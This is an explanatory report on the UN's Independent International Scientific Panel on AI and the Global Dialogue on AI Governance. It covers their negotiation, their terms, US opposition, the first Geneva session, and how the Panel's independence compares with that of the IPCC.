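# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

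## How the two bodies were created and what the resolution says

The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly. The Panel's 40 experts assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and report every year. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI and hear the Panel present its report. Neither body can make binding rules. The Panel began work in early 2026, and the Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva that July.

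### Origins

A temporary group of experts proposed both bodies. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI and gave it 12 months to recommend how countries should govern the technology together. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and there were more than 2,000 nominations for those places.

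The group's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), bases much of its case on a count of which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the G7 ministers' statement of 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit. Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, 48 of them in Africa and 44 in Asia and the Pacific. UN documents have repeated the figure of 118 ever since. The gap is real, but the sample exaggerates it a little, because it includes a G7 statement and so hardly any other country could have joined all seven. The count also leaves out the UN's own texts on AI.

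The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. The first was a scientific panel modeled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The panel would write an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI that could help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports whenever new risks appeared. The second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could, among other things, voluntarily tell each other about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The other five were an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

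The report came out on 19 September 2024. Three days later, member states adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a broad agreement on digital policy in which they promised to set up both the panel and the dialogue. The promise takes up two short clauses of paragraph 56, which the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reproduces in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. The panel was to have "balanced geographic representation" and to draw on existing research networks. Member states still had to negotiate how many experts it would have, who would choose them and what the dialogue would produce.

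### The drafts of 2025

The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led that negotiation as co-facilitators, the diplomats who draft a text and revise it after hearing objections. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) begins with a consultation on 17 January. The co-facilitators issued the first full text, the "zero draft", on 19 March, and governments went through it five times in April and May. The co-facilitators had issued four revisions by 17 July and issued a fifth on 1 August.

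Almost all of this happened among governments. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, complained that civil society, academia and industry were included only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The UN's calendar confirms the number, listing one consultation with stakeholders in February and one information session in April.

The zero draft described a larger and more complicated panel than the current one. A committee of 20 experts would direct the work, and a second committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, would contribute to it. The International Chamber of Commerce, which reproduced the draft's operative paragraphs in its comments, liked having a directing committee small enough to keep up with the technology (ICC, 2025). By revision 1, in May, the two committees had become a single panel of 40 (CADE, *Revised draft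 UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025). Negotiations over how much influence governments should have on the Panel continued through the later drafts.

The wording on military AI changed considerably from one document to the next. The Advisory Body's members named autonomous weapons among the serious questions that AI raises, and they suggested in a footnote that the UN's disarmament office could inform the dialogue about military systems. In the Compact, member states confined their commitments to "the non-military domain". Military AI was then left out for a while, both from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the outline that the co-facilitators circulated in February, and from the operative paragraphs of the zero draft.

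A passing reference to the non-military domain returned in revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, on 4 June. The preamble, or introductory part, recalled the Compact and described it as an agreement about that domain. Read strictly, those words limit only the Compact, not the two new bodies. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, already treated them as a limit on the bodies in its commentary *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). It objected that many AI systems are dual-use, with military and civilian applications, so the clause could exclude systems with obvious consequences for human rights.

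Revision 3 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, on 24 June, moved the limit from the Compact to the resolution, which then "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. This still left room for the scientists working under the resolution to write about military AI. Revision 4, on 17 July, ruled that out by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The final resolution has the same wording.

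The drafts came without published reasons for the change. At the adoption, Russia's delegate drew attention to the clause and gave as a reason that other forums already deal with the main military questions, above all the group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The clause does not define its limit. Software that picks targets for an air force is clearly outside it and a tool that reads X-rays is clearly inside it, but a general-purpose language model that both an army and a hospital use is harder to place.

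Several other terms moved over the same weeks.

| Text | Members' conflicts of interest | Cap on members | What governments would negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2, 4 June | Disclosure encouraged | None | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Disclosure required | Two per nationality | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Disclosure required | Two per affiliation | A declaration on priority areas |
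| Resolution, 26 August | Disclosure required | Two per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings", through consultations |

The form of the Dialogue's outcome was contentious. The ICC had argued in the spring that the Dialogue should concentrate on exchanging experience and avoid resolutions or declarations, which require diplomats to bargain over every phrase. The Group of 77 and China, the negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, wanted a definite outcome. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the retreat from a negotiated declaration to "common understandings" as the most significant difference between revision 4 and the final text.

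The bloc did better on its other main demand, help for poorer countries. In June it had refused to support revision 2, which described one of the Dialogue's themes only as "capacity gaps". Revision 3 expanded that theme to cover access to AI applications, high-performance computing and training in developing countries, and added a paragraph on the subject for the rest of the UN system. The timing suggests that the refusal had some effect.

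### The terms for the Panel

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), has twelve numbered paragraphs over four pages. The Panel must synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but does not have to run its own experiments. It must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the experts can present evidence relevant to governments' choices but cannot tell them what to choose. They can add thematic briefs when they think a subject needs one. These briefs are what remains of the Advisory Body's quarterly digests and special reports.

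Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. The Secretary-General first publishes selection criteria and issues an open call for applications. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, considering expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for government nominees. The General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

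The members elect two co-chairs and as many as three vice-chairs from among themselves. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs brief the General Assembly on the Panel's progress and hear what governments think of it.

### The terms for the Dialogue

The Dialogue meets once a year, half as often as the Advisory Body had proposed, alternating between Geneva and New York and coinciding with a larger UN event. The 2026 session was held alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, and the 2027 session is to be held alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation in New York. Each session has a plenary meeting open to governments and other participants, a segment for senior government figures, the presentation of the Panel's report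 and thematic discussions.

The resolution has seven themes for these discussions:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to computing power and skills in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- how far different countries' approaches to governing AI are compatible
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
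- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The exchange of reports on AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had wanted, is not on the list.

For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which is the session's regular output and does not need governments' approval. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are also to consult governments and reach the "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, which then go into a general review of the Compact later that year.

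### Money and the 2027 review

The resolution gives neither body its own budget. The Secretary-General must find staff support "within existing resources and mandates", and the Assembly encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to donate, for instance to pay for travel from developing countries. Such gifts must be public. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with people from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Soon after the resolution was adopted, Mishra and Manger (2025) pointed out in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the office had secured only a few posts and itself relied heavily on voluntary funding.

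The official cost estimate is small. In the automatic transcript of the adoption meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), a Secretariat official reads out $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 for each year after that. These sums exclude travel and daily allowances, which the Secretariat expected donors to cover, and many of the costs of the meetings, which nobody could estimate before their format was settled. The true cost must be higher, and the British delegate said he regretted that governments were deciding without knowing it.

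Governments "may" consider and decide whether the terms of both bodies should continue when they review the Compact, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. In drafts up to revision 2, a review was certain. The resolution has no rule for what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

### Adoption and launch

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, after the presiding officer asked whether members wished to adopt it and no one objected. The library record of the draft lists the Assembly's President as its submitter. An earlier resolution, 78/265 of March 2024, addressed trustworthy AI for sustainable development and created neither body.

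Rahimi-Midani wrote that all 193 member states had reached consensus, but this did not mean that they all agreed with the whole text. Argentina's delegate stated for the record that his country dissociated itself from the entire resolution, and the United States dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals.

Iraq, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77 (2025), warned that nobody should mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building. The group then joined the consensus and called the result "balanced and forward-looking". Iran was more direct about what the bloc had failed to get, including a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years and fellowships for people from developing countries. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the process had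 been tougher than expected and that the EU was "not entirely satisfied" either. The EU's priorities throughout had been a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to more than governments.

The Dialogue formally opened a month later, on 25 September 2025, with a three-hour meeting at UN headquarters in New York. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025) lists Spain's prime minister, Costa Rica's foreign minister and a Chinese vice minister among the opening speakers. Later speakers had three minutes, or five if they spoke for a group of countries, before the microphone cut out. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) described the aim as giving every country, large or small, a voice in shaping AI.

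Guterres used his *Secretary-General's remarks* to open the call for Panel candidates, the only practical step taken that day, and promised that the Panel would be "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied before the call closed on 31 October. In February 2026, the Assembly voted to appoint the 40 candidates Guterres had recommended. Their term runs until 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026).

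## Whether the UN is the right place: supporters, the United States and the first Dialogue

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Six months earlier, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass with narrow reservations. Its delegate now objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition this century.

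Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, because of the expert's links to Russian state institutions. The UN's account includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia, so the only objection it records to the UN's role came from the United States. Another 72 member states did not vote, which makes the majority slightly less overwhelming than it sounds.

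### The case for the UN

Supporters argue that AI governance efforts elsewhere leave out many countries. They usually cite a United Nations count, published in September 2024, which found 118 countries outside all seven of the initiatives it covered. By April 2025 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, was describing 118 countries as "absent from major AI governance discussions". That claim is broader than the count supports, since a country outside the seven initiatives could still discuss AI at other UN bodies.

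The narrower claim is still enough for the supporters' argument. According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), countries with advanced AI sectors have written most of the existing frameworks, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Guterres responds that the Dialogue gives every country a seat for the first time.

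The Group of 77 and China want resources as well as a say in decisions. At the February vote, Uruguay's delegate repeated the bloc's call for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in AI governance. Pakistan's technology minister told the Geneva meeting in July that inclusion meant a voice in writing the rules and was "an empty promise" without investment. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance".

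China has its own interest in this argument. In September 2025 it warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and its vice foreign minister condemned technological barriers, a clear reference to American export controls. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, interprets China's support for the UN as partly an attempt to weaken American leadership. That seems right, but China's motives have little bearing on whether the developing countries' complaint is fair.

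The EU cares more about evidence. Its delegate argued at Geneva that governments were making large decisions on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that they needed a common factual baseline to avoid a race to the bottom (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). This argument depends much more on American participation than the argument for giving poorer countries a seat. A forum can give those countries a voice without the United States, but it can hardly stop a race to the bottom if the leading competitor rejects the process.

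### The American objection

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI or to govern it globally (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States was absent from the Dialogue's launch the next day, although Microsoft and Meta spoke.

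Part of the objection is about who shapes the rules. The Trump administration complained in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the passage.

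In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said the UN Dialogue was one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that a focus on speculative risks would entrench existing companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered those countries American chips and models that they could own and adapt, with loans to pay for them and volunteers to help install them.

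This directly answers the supporters, since it implies that a poor country gains more from buying AI than from discussing it at the UN. It also fits what many governments want. More than 1,500 people and organisations sent written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and governments were the only group that put capacity-building first. But ministers at Geneva also asked for shared computing power and a say over the rules, and an export programme does not give them that say.

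The American tone softened somewhat over the summer. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not decided how far to go. The United States then sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she described voluntary cooperation between government and industry as "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges, invited other countries to adopt American AI, and did not repeat the charge of overreach.

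That charge is weak as a description of resolution 79/325, because neither body can regulate anything, but it is stronger as a prediction. Member states are supposed to reach "common understandings" in 2027, and Guterres wants to go much further. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged them to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A government that does not want such a framework therefore has some reason to object early.

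American reluctance also predates this administration. Devex reported in 2024 that the Biden administration was dampening the UN's hopes of a central role in AI governance, in the same year that the administration led an Assembly resolution on the subject. The present administration does work with other countries on AI in groups that it leads. In June 2026 it and 34 others signed a statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Costa Rica, which had helped negotiate resolution 79/325, joined Pax Silica at that summit. El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva meeting two weeks later, and the EU joined there too. These governments evidently don't think they have to choose between the UN and US-led groups.

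### Doubts among sympathisers

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want the UN to succeed. The British research institute Chatham House, in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), called the new bodies a symbolic triumph but "mostly powerless". They cannot enforce anything, they depend on voluntary funding that might come from technology companies, and they must work amid the rivalry between the United States and China. The institute also doubted that such bodies could respond to a sudden crisis, for example in biosecurity. It still thought the attempt worthwhile, because norms can influence governments without binding them.

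CSIS was more worried about the absence of the United States, and judged that Washington's rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance". Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States might therefore not be part of any global agreement on how to respond after an AI disaster.

Chatham House warned in 2025 that meeting in Geneva and New York would also create financial, travel and visa barriers to attendance. Richardson, who took notes at Geneva, heard African representatives complain of high visa refusal rates and propose "AI passports" for experts (*The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, 2026). Civil society coalitions later asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice for speakers, and a way to contribute without a speaking slot (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*). None of these accounts includes the number of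 visa refusals, so it is hard to tell how many people the barriers kept away.

### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The closing speech gave figures of 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 states, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Some of the difference must be between people who registered and people who attended. Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but although all were invited, not all attended.

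The co-chairs compressed the resolution's seven themes into four:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- the divide between countries in infrastructure and skills
- safe, secure and trustworthy systems
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

Each theme had its own discussion. A further session compared the Dialogue with other international efforts, and ministers made national statements.

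In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) said the meeting should not be "two days of scripted national statements in plenary format". The meeting narrowly met this low standard. The thematic discussions mixed officials with companies and researchers, but the ministers' statements ran over from the first day into the second, and many ministers spent most of their few minutes on their own national strategies.

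Some countries brought proposals. Bahrain was leading exploratory work on a study for a global AI treaty, Chile wanted a network of countries that would test AI systems under common rules, and Thailand offered itself as a testing ground. Zimbabwe and Pakistan backed a global fund for AI. The Dialogue had no procedure for deciding on any of these proposals. The fund would address the complaint about money most directly, but when a reporter asked how large it would be, the Assembly's President, Annalena Baerbock, said she could not give numbers.

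Although the Dialogue is limited to non-military AI, some speakers also discussed military uses. In his opening speech, Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons, and Iraq's minister wanted AI kept out of warfare altogether.

According to a count presented at the Geneva meeting, UN agencies had 623 projects to help countries build AI capacity, but only 87 of them, about one in seven, involved more than one agency. The UN's own work therefore appears quite fragmented, although supporters often present the UN as the cure for fragmented AI governance. The agencies presented an expanded online catalogue of these projects at the meeting, and the co-chairs set up another site where governments and organisations can list their initiatives and look for partners.

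### What the co-chairs recorded as agreement

The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential. The third is that everyone must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which makes the UN a "distinctive convening platform".

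Governments did not have to approve these words, so "convergence" is the co-chairs' judgment. The Trump administration has not accepted the fourth point. The other three are so general that probably no government would oppose them.

None of the four areas deals specifically with the safety of the most capable AI systems, although safety was one of the meeting's four themes and most groups other than governments had ranked it first in their submissions. Capacity, which governments had ranked first, appears in two of the areas. The areas also contain no amounts of money, deadlines or prohibitions. Civil society groups had asked for several bans, including on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

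### The child safety pledge

Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, but some accounts gave the impression that the meeting had produced one. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), for example, told journalists that under "the UN's new Child Safety pledge" AI developers have to prove that their technology is safe for children. InternetUA's *Гутерреш закликав розробити глобальні правила для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters's coverage, lists the terms he proposed: companies would show that a system is safe before children can use it, systems could not generate sexualised images of children, and a chatbot would hand a child in distress over to a human.

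At the first day's press conference, a reporter from the AFP news agency asked whether the pledge was ready to endorse. Baerbock and the co-chairs talked at length about protecting children but did not answer the question, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

On the margins of the Dialogue in Geneva, and not as a decision of it, France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition on children's rights and AI with 18 states and several UN agencies (the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026)). The coalition published a plan for 2026 and 2027 on 22 September, during the General Assembly. According to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), in *딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의*, the plan includes common criteria for judging how AI affects children, access for outside researchers and,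 in the long run, approval before release for AI services that claim to benefit children. This voluntary coalition's plan is more specific than anything in the four areas of convergence.

### How much of this is new

The UN had discussed AI with nearly all its members before the Dialogue. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* says UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has 193 signatories, and calls UNESCO the most influential international organisation in the field. The Recommendation is not binding, and neither is anything the Dialogue might produce, but it gave governments an agreed text, which the Dialogue did not. Chad's minister was still citing it as a foundation at Geneva.

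The ITU has run its AI for Good summits for years, and the 2025 summit included an "AI Governance Dialogue" with ministers. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports more than ten thousand stakeholders representing around 170 countries. Not all of these were government delegations, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 163 of 2026, but the reach was plainly similar. That meeting also ended with a co-chairs' summary, which the ITU suggested as an input for the new Dialogue (ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025)). The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one on trustworthy AI, led by the United States, and one on capacity-building, sponsored by China.

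So Guterres's claim that every country has a seat for the first time needs some qualification. The Dialogue adds a General Assembly mandate for repeated meetings on AI governance, with a scientific report to discuss at each one. But participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August noted that the Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more, whereas the Panel's members have three-year terms.

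### Other forums and the months since Geneva

The ITU added another body that July, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has roughly 44 members and brings heads of state and government together with company executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Rwanda's president, Salesforce's chief executive and the head of the ITU launched it on 2 July, and it first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

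The Commission is not part of resolution 79/325, though it is easy to confuse with the Dialogue because both met in Geneva that week. It gives American companies a place in a UN setting while their government keeps its distance, and Nvidia's chief executive is a member. But most of the world's governments are not members, so the Commission is far less universal than the Dialogue, and universality was the main argument for using the UN.

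China presents the UN as the main venue for AI governance but is also creating its own international body. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. According to the August summary, participants noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and they worried that this organization and Pax Silica would together divide AI governance into two camps. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate such efforts without creating new frameworks.

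The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They will have to seek the "common understandings" under a new Secretary-General, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December. In Barbados he also asked countries to be more open with each other about serious AI incidents and near misses, the subject governments left out of the Dialogue's themes in 2025.

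## Whether the Panel is independent: the comparison with the IPCC

The High-level Advisory Body took the IPCC as a partial model for its scientific panel, but governments then dropped most of the features that give them control over the IPCC's work. Whether this makes the Panel more independent depends on whom it is supposed to be independent from. At the Panel's first briefing to the General Assembly, on 19 June, France asked for detachment from "any considerations of power and money", Pakistan worried mostly about large technology companies, and Russia wanted a politically neutral text that kept to non-military AI (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript).

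### How the IPCC works

IPCC scientists assess research that others have published, and governments take part at nearly every stage. Governments help define the questions, experts assess the evidence and draft the reports, and governments then review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A plenary of all member states writes the rules on conflicts of interest, the preparation of reports and the role of each expert, and a smaller leadership group, the bureau, administers them. This account comes mainly from Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

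A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, while IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, takes about three. Much of that time goes into reviewing drafts, which makes the final text harder to fault. But governments also approve the summary line by line, so any of them can object to any phrase, and Oweke notes that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. In return, the IPCC gains political acceptance, since a government that has agreed to each sentence can't easily dismiss the summary afterwards.

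The Panel differs from this on almost every point.

| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments choose the leadership, which selects the authors | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who sets the questions | Governments, with the experts | The members, within a non-military mandate |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The members |
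| How long a report takes | Six to seven years | One year, and about four months for the first |
| Who writes the rules | A plenary of all member states | The co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| How experts declare interests | In confidence, to a standing committee | Under a duty to disclose, with no public declarations |

At the June briefing, the Panel's co-chairs, Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, explained how the Panel works in practice. The members chose seven working group themes, ranging from advances in AI science to child safety, and ranked the groups they wanted to join. All members could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts.

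Governments could make requests, and they made many. The EU proposed a list of subjects for thematic briefs, and the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would have "concrete and actionable recommendations". China also asked separately for practical recommendations. Bengio answered that the Panel would not recommend anything, because if it did, it would be "very quickly politicized".

The members also agreed in April on what to do if one of them objected strongly to a conclusion. Each could read the finished report and refuse to sign off on it. A single member's refusal would be noted at the end of the report but could not stop publication. Nobody refused. Ressa acknowledged that when 40 scientists must agree, they "build toward the center", so she told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The pressure towards cautious wording therefore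 remains even when governments take no part in the drafting.

### The dispute over a channel for governments

In the 2025 negotiations, the bloc of 134 developing countries wanted what Oweke, who represented it in UN negotiations on AI, calls a "tenuous link" between governments and the Panel. Governments would have guided the Panel on administration and governance, and would have had more influence over nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the experts. Oweke took part in this dispute, which may have influenced his description of the bloc's demand as modest.

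One argument for a formal channel between governments and the panel is fairness. Countries that import nearly all their AI have questions that researchers in California or Beijing may not think to ask, and a panel with no formal link to governments can ignore those questions. Another argument is practical, since governments can easily shelve reports they had no part in.

The case against line-by-line approval by governments is that they would use it to influence the report. Several are competing to lead in AI, and others have a strong interest in what a report concludes about surveillance or disinformation. The United States, which opposed the Panel's appointment, could have used the procedure to hold up the first report indefinitely. The 193 governments would also probably have been unable to agree on 40 or 50 pages about AI agents before the systems described were out of date.

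The richer countries seem to have been right about approval of the text but to have gone too far on the rules. A plenary can decide how experts declare their interests, or when they must withdraw from a discussion, without deciding what they write about cyberattacks. Governments couldn't agree on such rules and passed what Oweke describes as "a vague resolution out of political expediency". The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore had to both invent and apply the procedures while writing a report in a few months with colleagues who mostly met online and mostly did not know the UN.

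In 2024, before the Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, argued for a UN process with deep involvement by member states, similar to the IPCC's. It reasoned that the UN's great advantage is its universal membership, which a report written only by scientists would not use. Carnegie accepted that such a process would take years, and wanted independent scientists to assess the risks of advanced AI separately and more often. The Panel belongs to the UN, but scientists run it, a combination Carnegie had advised against.

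In their Oxford proposal, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in which experts would do the drafting but an advisory council would approve the annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. No single government could then have blocked a report, although a large enough group could. To save time, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each working group publish a report and an update six months later, so that the experts could start on the annual report from early findings. Working groups could also publish preliminary drafts as soon as the groups themselves had approved them.

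This would probably have given the Panel more political acceptance than it has now, but made it somewhat slower. How much credibility it would have lost is harder to estimate. If the council had weakened a passage that a working group had already published, anyone could have compared the two versions. That would have embarrassed the council, but it would also have started a public quarrel about every report.

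### Who the members are

More than 2,600 people applied, about 65 for each place. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates independently: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat. Guterres recommended exactly as many people as there were places, so governments could accept or reject his choices but had no reserve list. This limits bargaining between governments, but it also puts a lot of trust in the Secretary-General's office.

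The Panel's 19 women and 21 men are nationals of 37 countries. The places where they work are a bit less diverse. For instance, the members from Iran, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities.

Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The biographies in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* show who they are:

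- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, from Ethiopia, leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral, from France, leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel, from Germany, is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese, from Italy, is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

These four meet the resolution's cap of two members per affiliation because each works for a different company. That cap does not limit how many members can come from one industry. All four work for American companies, but the cap on nationality applies only to the members' own nationality, and none of them is American.

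The four members from industry make up a tenth of the Panel, too few to control it, and they have no veto. It makes sense to include some, because companies do much of the research on the most capable systems and a panel without anyone who had seen that work from the inside would know less. The industry members' share of the seats matters less than whether a Meta employee, for example, may draft a passage on a subject where Meta has money at stake. In June the EU asked how the Panel handled such conflicts and kept members' employers away from its deliberations. Ressa listed disclosures that members keep updating, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who can attend meetings and see documents. She did not mention any rule that members must step aside when their employer's interests are at stake.

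Ties to governments raise similar problems. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee out of concern about a potential conflict of interest. The nominee is evidently Andrei Neznamov, the Panel's only Russian member. He is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority-owned by the state, and he chairs the country's national commission on AI ethics. Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The war obviously contributed to Ukraine's objection, but disclosure rules exist for interests such as a senior post at a state-controlled bank.

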